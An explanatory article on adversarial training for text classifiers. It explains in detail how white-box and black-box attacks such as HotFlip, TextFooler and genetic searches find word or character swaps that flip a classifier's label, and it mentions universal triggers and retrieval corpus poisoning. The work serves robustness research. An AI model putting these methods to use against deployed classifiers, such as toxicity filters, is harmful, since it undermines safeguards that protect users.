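# The cost of adversarial training for text classifiers, and fast white-box attacks that reduce it

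## What is adversarial training, and what does it involve for a text classifier?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, a program repeatedly alters inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, and the classifier then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers first developed the method for images, where a suitable alteration takes little computation to find. A text classifier sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews or news topics. Its altered inputs usually have to be real texts, and finding them can take far longer than the training itself.

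In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier that reads news items character by character, then changed its answers by altering single letters. The classifier assigned an item about the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism" to World with a probability of 57%. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it assigned the item to Sci/Tech with a probability of 95%. In another item, the misspelling "oBposition" changed the answer from World (75%) to Business (94%). Such changes affect people much less. Crowd workers who labelled 300 intact and 300 altered items reached a median accuracy of 87.49% on the intact items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

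Those items come from AG's News, one of two datasets that recur in this research. It holds 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four equal classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The other dataset, IMDB, holds 50,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, half for training and half for testing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, count an average of 208 words per review and 44 per news item; Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, count 268 and 40. A review therefore has roughly five to seven times as many words to change.

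The Soweto item with "mooP" is an adversarial example, an input with a slight change that makes the classifier get it wrong without changing its correct label. An attack is a procedure that searches for such an example. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and its gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change in each number affects the model's error. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which it gets through queries that each run the classifier once on a candidate text. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction for attacks on deployed models. The threat model specifies what an attacker knows and what an attacker may change. Someone who trains a classifier always has its parameters, so they can train with a white-box attack even when the attackers they worry about will have only black-box access.

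### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula. Adapted to text, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a text and y for its correct label. The pair (x, y) comes from a distribution D, which the training set approximates, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. S(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Mądry and colleagues, who worked on images, wrote x + δ instead of x′, because an image is already a grid of numbers and one can add a small disturbance δ to it.

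The inner maximum in the formula is the loss on the permitted version of a text on which the current model does worst, and the attack is the search for that version. Training is the search for the parameters that make this worst loss small on average, which is the outer minimum. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The intact Soweto item, which ordinary training would use, has a loss of about 0.56. On the altered version, which adversarial training would use instead, the model gives the correct label, World, a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least 3.0.

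If the worst loss is small for every text, no permitted change can fool the model. Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the main attraction of the formula, but it holds only if the attack finds the true maximum. A practical attack returns some member of S(x) whose loss may be well below the maximum, in which case training minimises an underestimate of the worst loss. In Yang and colleagues' formula for training on real altered texts, the output of a particular attack replaces the maximum.

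Most practical versions also keep the original text in the sum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained image classifiers on

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

where x_adv is the adversarial example and α sets the balance. They used α = 0.5 throughout and did not look for a better value. For text, Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, add the clean loss to α times the adversarial loss and set α to 1, which comes to the same equal weighting. The reason for the mixture is practical. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports better results from it than from the pure min-max formula, because it helps the model stay accurate on unaltered inputs. The device is still current: *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a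 detector with a parameter α for the effective share of adversarial data, so that α = 0 gives ordinary training. (Anyone comparing settings across papers has to check which of the two terms α multiplies.)

### One training step, and why the attack has to run again

Training goes through the data in small batches. With an attack in the loop, one step looks like this:

1. Take a batch of texts with their labels.
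2. Run the attack on each text against the model with its present parameters, and give the result the original label.
3. Compute the loss on the original and the altered texts.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, and move θ a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

The last step treats the altered texts as fixed inputs, so the update is the same as in ordinary training. All the extra computation is in step 2. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, follow this scheme closely and fill half of each batch with originals and half with adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi run the attack before each epoch (one full pass through the training data) instead of before each update. Attacks on text often need other neural networks, which use graphics processor memory that the model being trained also needs.

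After step 4, the model is slightly different, so a text that fooled it before may no longer do so, and other texts may now fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues described their method as continually updating the supply of adversarial examples to match the current model.

Ivgi and Berant compared generating adversarial examples once with generating new ones throughout training. In the offline version, they trained a model, attacked it once on every training text, and trained a new model on the original texts plus the resulting adversarial examples. In the online version, they ran the same attack, a search through synonym substitutions, at every training step. The model was BERT, a pretrained language model that many text classifiers build on. On IMDB, it correctly classified 41.2% of test reviews under attack after ordinary training, 54.3% after offline training, and 78.9% after online training.

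The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of freshness, since online training also uses more distinct altered texts than training on a single batch generated in advance. The gain also depends on the data. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the two versions reached nearly the same accuracy, 84.6% and 85.3%. The average sentence there has only about 28 permitted variants, so a second attack has little left to find. For long texts, though, the result strongly supports repeating the attack, which makes its speed important. Ivgi and Berant allowed up to 1,000 queries for one adversarial example. A slow attack is tolerable when someone runs it once to test a finished model, but training repeats it for each attacked text in every epoch.

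### How a text enters a model, and what an attack may change

To turn text into numbers that a classifier can use, a program first splits it into tokens, which may be characters, whole words, or the word fragments that BERT uses. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere. If the vocabulary were the 26 lower-case letters, changing "mood" to "moop" would move the 1 in the last vector from the fourth position to the sixteenth. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of real numbers that the model adjusts during training. The character model in *HotFlip* uses 25 numbers per character. The computation is continuous from the embeddings onward, and gradients can be computed back to the input. The input itself is discrete, so a token cannot be nine-tenths "d" and one-tenth "p".

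The set S(x) therefore has to be a set of real texts, and two kinds of change dominate. In synonym substitution, each word has a synonym set, the list of words that an attack may put in its place. "Such an amazing movie!" may become "Such an extraordinary film". Ivgi and Berant limit the number of changed words to

$$D = \lceil d\cdot|x| \rceil$$

where |x| is the number of words in the text and d is commonly 0.1 or 0.2. At d = 0.1, a review of 242 words may lose up to 25 of them.

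A dictionary synonym may not fit the sentence. "Similar" can replace "like" in some places, but not where "like" is a verb, so attacks filter their candidates. Ivgi and Berant discard a substitution if it changes the part of speech, raises the text's perplexity (its unpredictability to a language model) by more than 25%, or changes the meaning too much. They measure the change in meaning with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. They had seen TextFooler, a widely used black-box synonym attack with looser filters, replace "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. This reversed the verdict and therefore the correct label, so the new text was not an adversarial example. Li and colleagues set similar limits so that different defences face the same test: at most 50 synonyms per word, a minimum similarity score between the old and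 new text, and changes to no more than 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a review.

Researchers disagree about how well such filters work. When Ivgi and Berant had graduate students label texts from their stricter set, the students were right on 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 98% of the originals. Accuracy dropped more on questions about encyclopaedia paragraphs, from 89% to 83.5%. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, are more sceptical about changing words. They cite a finding by the developers of TextGrad, another attack, that 56.5% of its results altered the meaning of the sentence.

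Abad Rocamora and colleagues prefer changes to characters, which they measure by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. S(x) is the set of all texts within distance k of x, and a model is k-robust at x if it gives all of them the same label as x.

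Real words and characters are not the only things one can disturb. Discrete adversarial training uses actual altered texts, as in everything described so far. Embedding-space adversarial training leaves the text alone and adds a small vector δ to its embeddings. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, who call this continuous adversarial training, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(v(x)+\delta),\, y)$$

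where v(x) is the sequence of embeddings, f_θ is the model and ε caps the size of the disturbance. The usual way to look for δ comes from images: projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several small gradient steps and stays within the permitted distance. Nobody needs a synonym set for this. But v(x) + δ generally corresponds to no text that anyone could write, so it is an open question how far resistance to such disturbances carries over to changed words. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* uses disturbances to a text's numerical features as a short cut, and calls them "only very crude proxies" for real rewording.

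### Counting the cost and the benefit

The computation used in training can be measured in forward passes, which compute the model's output for a text, and backward passes, which compute the gradients. Ordinary training on N texts for E epochs takes NE of each. PGD with T steps adds T backward passes per text per epoch. By Yang and colleagues' count, this brings the total to NE(T + 1) backward passes, or eleven times the ordinary number when T is 10. At that setting, one epoch of BERT on IMDB took them about two hours on a single graphics processor. Black-box attacks rely on queries, which require only forward passes.

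Pass counts do not depend on the machine, but they leave out the time an attack spends outside the classifier, for instance in the sentence encoder that checks each candidate's meaning. The overhead ratio includes this time, because it divides the time for adversarial training by the time for ordinary training of the same model on the same data. For the IMDB experiment above, Ivgi and Berant report ratios of 60 for the offline version and 270.7 for the online one.

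Two measures describe what the expense buys. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change them. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts it only over texts that the model classified correctly to begin with, so that ordinary mistakes do not pass for successful attacks. On that definition the two are linked:

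$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Li and colleagues report that an ordinary BERT model has a clean accuracy of 94.5% and that TextFooler's success rate against it is 79.6%. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the attack's failure rate predicts an accuracy of 19.3% under attack, close to the 19.1% they measured.

Both measures make a model look more robust than it is when the attack is weak, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports a classifier whose accuracy fell from 91.57% on clean text to 82.22% under the attack that Yoo and Qi designed for training, which made about 27 queries per text. The same classifier's accuracy fell to 56.89% under an evolutionary search that made about 204 queries per text.

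## Why is an attack cheap for images and expensive for text?

A small change to any of the numbers in a digital image gives another image. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this fact in 2014. A forward and a backward pass give the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The attack then shifts each value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

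$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The sign function reduces each derivative to +1 or −1. At ε = 8/255, a common setting for small photographs, every value moves by 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The attack can treat pixel values as continuous with almost no loss, although image files store them as discrete whole numbers. This works because the steps are small and even, and any combination of values is a picture.

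### How attacks on images became cheap

One large step works well only if the loss rises in a roughly straight line. PGD depends less on this because it computes a new gradient for each of its smaller steps, but with K steps, training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took 780 minutes ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step PGD attack. Two earlier teams had needed 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, which is far larger.

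Shafahi and colleagues removed most of this extra computation. The backward pass that computes gradients for the model's parameters can also compute the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra work, so their "free" method updates the model and the disturbance together. Because this allows only one attack step per pass, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row to build up a stronger disturbance, and it cuts the number of epochs by a factor of m to keep the total number of passes constant. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes. The resulting model classified 46.33% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, against 45.53% for the model trained with seven-step PGD. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four graphics processors.

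In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to the single step of FGSM and changed its starting point. When the attack started from the unaltered image, the trained model had 0% accuracy under PGD, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. Starting from a random point within the permitted range raised that accuracy to 44%. With a slightly longer step, they reached 45% after six minutes of training, while earlier papers had reported 10 hours for "free" training and 80 hours for PGD.

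Most of that gap has little to do with the attack. Wong and colleagues also used a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, and when they gave the older methods the same help, the differences shrank:

| Training method | Forward and backward passes per image per epoch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs to reach 45% | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free", m = 8 | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
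| One-step FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

Training with the quicker attack is about 2.8 times faster than training with PGD, and the general speed-ups account for the rest of the drop from 80 hours. The seconds per epoch are in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 8.0, almost exactly proportional to the pass counts. For images, the number of passes predicts the running time well because the attack does little besides run the classifier.

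Later work has largely tried to make the single step reliable. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start is not enough for larger disturbances. At ε = 16/255, one-step training gave 22.24% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries each image's disturbance over from one epoch to the next. According to *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), starting points fitted to each image give better robustness than random ones, but storing past disturbances takes more memory. The problem was still open in 2026, when *SORA* (2026) included plain FGSM training as a baseline for how well other methods avoid the collapse. Since 2020, however, an epoch of one-step training has taken only about as long as two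 ordinary epochs.

### Why the same step fails on words

An attack on a text classifier can shift a word's embedding just as FGSM shifts a pixel, but it then has to turn the shifted vector back into a word, which is difficult.

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, and that in the review "a good film" the word "good" sat at (2, 2). Let "bad" sit at (1, 2.5) and "decent" at (2.5, 3). If the loss rises when the first coordinate falls and the second grows, the sign step moves "good" by ε to the left and by ε upwards. The distances from the new point to the three words are:

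| Step | New point | To "good" | To "bad" | To "decent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | (1.7, 2.3) | 0.42 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| ε = 0.8 | (1.2, 2.8) | 1.13 | 0.36 | 1.32 |

Neither new point corresponds to a word. After the small step, the nearest word is still "good", so converting the vector back to text undoes the attack. After the large step, the nearest word is "bad", which reverses the verdict and so changes the correct label. "Decent" is the only real synonym of the three, but it is the farthest from both points. Taking several small steps, as PGD does, does not help. If the attack rounds to the nearest word after each step, it returns to "good" every time. If it rounds only at the end, it has the same problem as the single large step.

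Opposites often lie close together in real embeddings as well, because "good" and "bad" occur in the same kinds of sentence. Counter-fitted embeddings, which many synonym attacks use, move synonyms together and opposites apart, but this does not fully solve the problem. In one news item in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, an attack that uses such embeddings changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday. Attacks in the same experiments also replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities. These substitutions change the facts in a text without changing its correct topic label.

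### How many texts there are to search

An attack on text therefore has to choose among actual words, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a text has N words and each has M permitted substitutes, every position offers M + 1 options, since the original word may also stay. The options multiply, and one of the combinations is the original text itself, so the number of altered texts is

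$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

A text of two words with two substitutes for each word has 3² − 1 = 8 altered versions. A review of 200 words with 50 substitutes for each word has 51²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 3 × 10³⁴¹. Even if the attack may change at most 20 of the 200 words, about 1.5 × 10⁶¹ versions remain. A classifier that processed a million of them per second would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ years.

When a text is short and the rules are strict, an attack can try every permitted variant. Ivgi and Berant counted about 28 such variants on average for the single sentences they examined. The search is difficult mainly for long texts with large synonym sets.

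If the effect of each substitution didn't depend on the others, an attack could test every substitute once and combine the best ones. This would take NM queries, or 10,000 for the review. Because words interact, this method isn't guaranteed to find the worst text, but practical attacks do something similar, changing one word at a time and keeping whichever change hurts the classifier most.

### TextFooler, step by step

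TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is an attack of this kind and works as follows:

1. Query the classifier on the original text. Then delete each word in turn and query again. The more the probability of the correct label drops, the more important the word.
2. Take the most important word and look up its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. The implementation in TextAttack, a software library of text attacks, takes 50 and skips common function words.
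3. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech, and those that change the meaning of the text too much according to a sentence encoder.
4. Query the classifier on the text with each remaining neighbour. If one changes the predicted label, stop. Otherwise keep the most damaging one and go on to the next word in the ranking.

On a 200-word review, the first step takes 201 queries before the attack changes anything. Each word the attack then tries to replace takes up to 50 more. An attack that goes through 20 words makes up to 1,201 queries, and one that goes through all 200 makes up to 10,201. These are upper limits because the filters remove some neighbours before they reach the classifier. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, which Jin and colleagues list among the method's advantages. An exhaustive search would take far more queries.

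This is still a lot for a training loop. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which TextFooler averaged 1,533 queries per IMDB review and 372 per AG's News item against an ordinary BERT model. If ranking took about 270 of the 1,533 queries, the rest would cover about 25 words with 50 substitutes each, or more words if the filters removed many substitutes. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to generate substitutes, averaged 2,237 queries on IMDB and 477 on AG's News.

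A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so an ordinary training update on one text takes roughly as long as three queries. At that rate, 1,533 queries take about as long as 500 ordinary updates on the same review. The ratio in actual running time is probably lower, though still in the hundreds, because attacks can run many queries in parallel and don't need to store intermediate results for a backward pass.

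Attacks on text also take longer as the training succeeds. The search stops as soon as the label changes, so it runs longer against a model that is harder to fool. When Yang and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on IMDB reviews, TextFooler averaged 1,246 queries against the ordinary model and 2,461 against one they had trained to be robust. Both counts come from attacks on test reviews, but the attack should also slow down from epoch to epoch during training. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't slow down in this way.

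### The price of keeping the meaning

Query counts leave out the filtering in the third step. If 20 words have 50 neighbours each, the sentence encoder may have to process up to 1,000 texts for a single review. A word's nearest neighbours don't change, so Yoo and Qi compute them once and store them. But the similarity of two whole texts depends on all the other words in them, so an attack has to compute it again for each new text.

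The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, also needs up to 9 GB of memory, according to Yoo and Qi. Wong and colleagues ran their image experiments on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with 11 GB. The encoder would leave little of that for training a BERT model, and this shortage is why Yoo and Qi run the attack only before each epoch. They also replace the encoder with one based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which takes a tenth of the memory.

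TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds per review. A2T, a faster attack designed for training, took about a third as long. The training set had 20,000 reviews, so running TextFooler once on each, for a single epoch, would take four days at that speed.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares three attacks and shows how far running time can diverge from the number of queries. One attack, BAE, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but then masks each word and uses BERT's language model to fill the gap. The replacements fit the sentence grammatically but may change its meaning. In one film review, BAE replaced "powerful" with "short". Another, a genetic attack, keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most damaging ones and adds random substitutions. It doesn't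 filter substitutions by part of speech or similarity.

On single-sentence film reviews with BERT as the classifier, A2T averaged 18 queries, BAE 63 and the genetic attack 133. BAE and the genetic attack took almost the same time for the whole test, 1,484 and 1,547 seconds respectively. With a small convolutional network as the classifier, the genetic attack still made more queries than BAE (92 against 59), but it took 66 seconds and BAE took 666. This is probably because a small classifier processes queries almost instantly, while BAE has to run its language model and sentence encoder whichever classifier it attacks. A faster classifier therefore saves much less time when an attack depends on heavy auxiliary models.

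The fast attack, A2T, was also the weakest. BERT's accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 60% under A2T, to 36% under BAE and to 20% under the genetic attack. On AG's News, A2T averaged 27 queries and lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, BAE averaged 123 and lowered it to 82%, and the genetic attack averaged 218 and lowered it to 73%. The genetic attack changed nearly twice as many words as the other two and used no filter, so better searching alone does not explain why it lowered accuracy more.

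### What a more thorough search costs

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares search procedures on the same sets of permitted texts, to separate the effect of the search from that of the rules about permitted changes. One test used BERT and Yelp reviews, with substitutes drawn from neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and strict limits on similarity. In the table, N is the number of words, M the number of substitutes per word, p the population size, and g the number of rounds.

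| Search procedure | Queries grow with | Attack success rate | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by gradient | NM | 33.2% | 55 |
| Words in random order | NM | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | NM | 33.7% | 189 |
| PWWS | NM | 35.3% | 259 |
| Greedy | N²M | 39.5% | 810 |
| Genetic | gpM | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 8N²M | 42.7% | 5,546 |
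| Particle swarm | gpNM | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The greedy search skips the ranking and instead tries every substitute at every position in each round, keeping the best single change. The number of queries therefore grows with the square of the text's length. Beam search does the same from the eight best texts so far. Particle swarm optimisation works with a population of texts, like the genetic attack, but tries all positions in each text. Here it used 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. The share of reviews for which it found an adversarial example was 13.5 percentage points higher than with ranking by deletion, but it made 107 times as many queries.

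PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) ranks words more thoroughly than TextFooler. It uses both how much the probability drops when a word is removed and how much the word's best substitute can lower it. To find the best substitutes, it has to test every substitute for every word before making its first change. In 8 of 15 experiments, it needed more queries than the greedy search, which still had a higher success rate on average. The genetic attack needed more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 experiments and had a higher success rate in only one.

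Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words when texts are long or time is limited, and they say a faster attack may justify a lower success rate in tasks such as adversarial training. The choice of search method makes little difference on single-sentence film reviews, where ranking by deletion took 29 queries and the greedy search took 35.

These counts are much lower than the 1,533 queries for TextFooler on IMDB for two reasons. First, the strict similarity limits leave few substitutes per word. When Yoo and colleagues took substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, the greedy search on the same Yelp reviews went from 810 queries to 3,668, and its success rate rose from 39.5% to 93.2%. Changing the permitted texts therefore affected the result far more than changing the search procedure did. Second, the counts cover only successful attacks. An attack fails only after trying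 everything it is allowed to try, and training has to run those attacks too.

### Attempts to save queries

Deletion ranking looks like the obvious place to reduce queries. On Yelp, an attack needed 61 queries when it tried words in random order and 189 when it ranked them first, so most of the 189 went into the ranking, which raised the success rate by less than four percentage points. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) proposes finding the important words by repeatedly halving the text. The attack removes each half in turn and continues with the half whose absence hurts the classifier more. In a 200-word review, this finds an influential word in about 16 queries instead of 200. The reported reduction in queries is up to 60%, with a smaller loss in effectiveness.

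That saving depends on how many words the attack has to change. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compares the two methods on IMDB reviews against a DistilBERT classifier, with no limit on the number of changed words. The halving method needed 484 queries per successful attack, and deletion ranking needed 425. Deletion ranking ranks all the words with a single round of N queries, while halving has to search again for each further word. Halving can also miss important words, and it altered 9% of the text, compared with 7% for deletion ranking.

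Belde and colleagues combine the two. Their best variant for this classifier first finds the most influential sentence and then ranks its words by deletion, which lowered the number of queries to 362 at a success rate of 98%. They report a reduction of up to 25.82%, but their example uses the halving method's 484 queries as the baseline. Compared with ordinary deletion ranking, the reduction is 15%. The attack still needs several hundred forward passes per review, while FGSM needs only one extra forward and backward pass per image.

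The ranking method that needed the fewest queries in the Yelp test uses the model's gradients, not just its outputs. It ranks all the words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding, which takes a single forward and backward pass. It needed 55 queries, compared with 189 for deletion ranking, and had nearly the same success rate. With the wider choice of substitutes from HowNet, it needed 189 queries, compared with 364 for deletion ranking, but it succeeded on 77.6% of the reviews, while deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9%.

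## How can one gradient replace thousands of queries?

The gradient ranking in the Yelp test only identifies which words to change, so the attack still queries the classifier with one substitute after another to find a replacement. *HotFlip*, the attack that changed "mood" to "mooP" in the Soweto item, gets both the position and the replacement from the same gradient. It runs one forward and one backward pass, then estimates the effect of every possible swap by subtraction.

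### A swap as a vector

In one-hot form, changing the "d" of "mood" to "p" moves a single 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues write this change as a vector v, with −1 at the old character, +1 at the new one and 0 everywhere else. Adding v to the one-hot form of the old text gives that of the new text.

The gradient predicts what this step does to the loss, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call J because they use L for the length of the text. It holds one derivative for every character of the alphabet at every position. Multiplying it by v gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss, and because v has only two non-zero entries, only two derivatives remain:

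$$J(x+v)-J(x)\;\approx\;\nabla_x J\cdot v\;=\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here i is the position, a is the old character, and b is the new one. The attack computes this difference for every position and every possible new character, and chooses the largest.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* why the gradient has an entry for "p" at a position where the text has "d". Looking up a token's embedding gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding table, and this product has a derivative with respect to every entry of the vector, including the zeros. The derivative at "p" is the rate at which the loss would rise if one mixed a small amount of "p" into that position. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant until "p" has fully replaced "d".

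The multiplication also gives a second form of the estimate, which is handier for words. Let w_a and w_b be the embeddings of the old and new word, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. By the chain rule, the derivative at word b is w_b · g, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} \;=\; w_b\cdot g - w_a\cdot g \;=\; (w_b-w_a)\cdot g$$

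The estimate is therefore the change in embedding multiplied by the embedding gradient. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) use it to find short strings of words that mislead a model whatever text follows them. Scoring the entire vocabulary at one position takes one such product per word, and they found that this took less computation than a single forward pass for all the models they considered. They also found that the linear estimate converged faster than projected gradient descent (PGD). *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same formula to select the token replacements in a model's output that would do the most harm to a second model trained on that output.

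### A worked example

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "very good film" as positive with a probability of 82%, which is a loss of 0.20. The embeddings have two coordinates, and "good" and "decent" are at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3), as in the earlier example. "Very" has two permitted substitutes, "good" has three and "film" has two. One forward and one backward pass give these gradients at the three positions:

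- "very": (0.2, −0.1)
- "good": (−0.4, 0.6)
- "film": (−0.2, 0.2)

The next table shows each change in embedding multiplied by the gradient at its position. The last column gives invented values for the true change in loss. In a real attack, measuring that change would require running the classifier on each new text.

| Swap | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
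|---|---|---|---|
| very → really | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| very → truly | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| good → decent | (0.5, 1) | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| good → fine | (−0.5, 0.5) | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| good → great | (1, −0.5) | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| film → movie | (0.5, 0) | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| film → picture | (−1, 0.5) | +0.30 | +0.10 |

For "decent", the calculation is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.40. Every move in the table ends on a real word, so the attack doesn't need to round to the nearest one. "Bad", at (1, 2.5), would have scored 0.70, more than any of the seven, so the attack still needs a synonym set to exclude it.

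"Fine" has the highest estimate, but swapping it in raises the true loss to 0.55, and the classifier still labels the review positive with a probability of 58%. "Decent" would have raised the loss to 0.82 and lowered the probability to 44%, which changes the label. The estimates rank these two words in the wrong order because the gradient describes only the slope at "good", while the loss curves upwards on the way to "decent" and flattens on the way to "fine". The estimate for "great" is impossible because it would bring the loss to −0.50, and this loss cannot fall below zero.

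Even so, the estimate gave the correct direction for all seven changes and ranked the best swap, "decent", second. An attack that queried the classifier on only the top two candidates would have found it with two queries instead of seven.

### How accurate the estimate is on real models

According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), the estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear around the text and that the rest of the text stays the same. Neither assumption is strictly true of a neural network.

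Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, compared estimated and true changes in loss for a German-to-English translation system. In every word of a test sentence, they made the character swap with the highest estimate, then compared the sum of the estimates with the actual rise in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean both measures put the sentences in the same order. The estimates also varied less than the true changes.

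Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the estimate is good enough to rank candidate changes. Their comparison supports this only indirectly, because it ranks whole sentences, while an attack must rank swaps within one sentence. Longer sentences also have more words to change, which probably raises both sums and inflates the correlation.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how well the gradient ranks individual swaps for a model that retrieves passages for search queries. The gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but an attack that tries only the top-ranked swap will usually miss the best one.

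Cardoso and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of that list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The estimate also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

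In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) built a variant of HotFlip that uses gradient estimates to discard most swaps, then runs the classifier on the rest. They compared it with plain HotFlip on a toxic-comment classifier, as part of work on training a second network to imitate the attack. Plain HotFlip uses a beam search, which they ran at three widths. The times below are calculated from the speed ratios they report and the 12 milliseconds per swap that their fastest method takes on one graphics card.

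| Search | Average swaps until the label changes | Approximate seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only, one text kept | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Estimates only, five texts kept | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Estimates only, ten texts kept | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Estimates, then exact checks, three texts kept | 3.2 | 6.5 |

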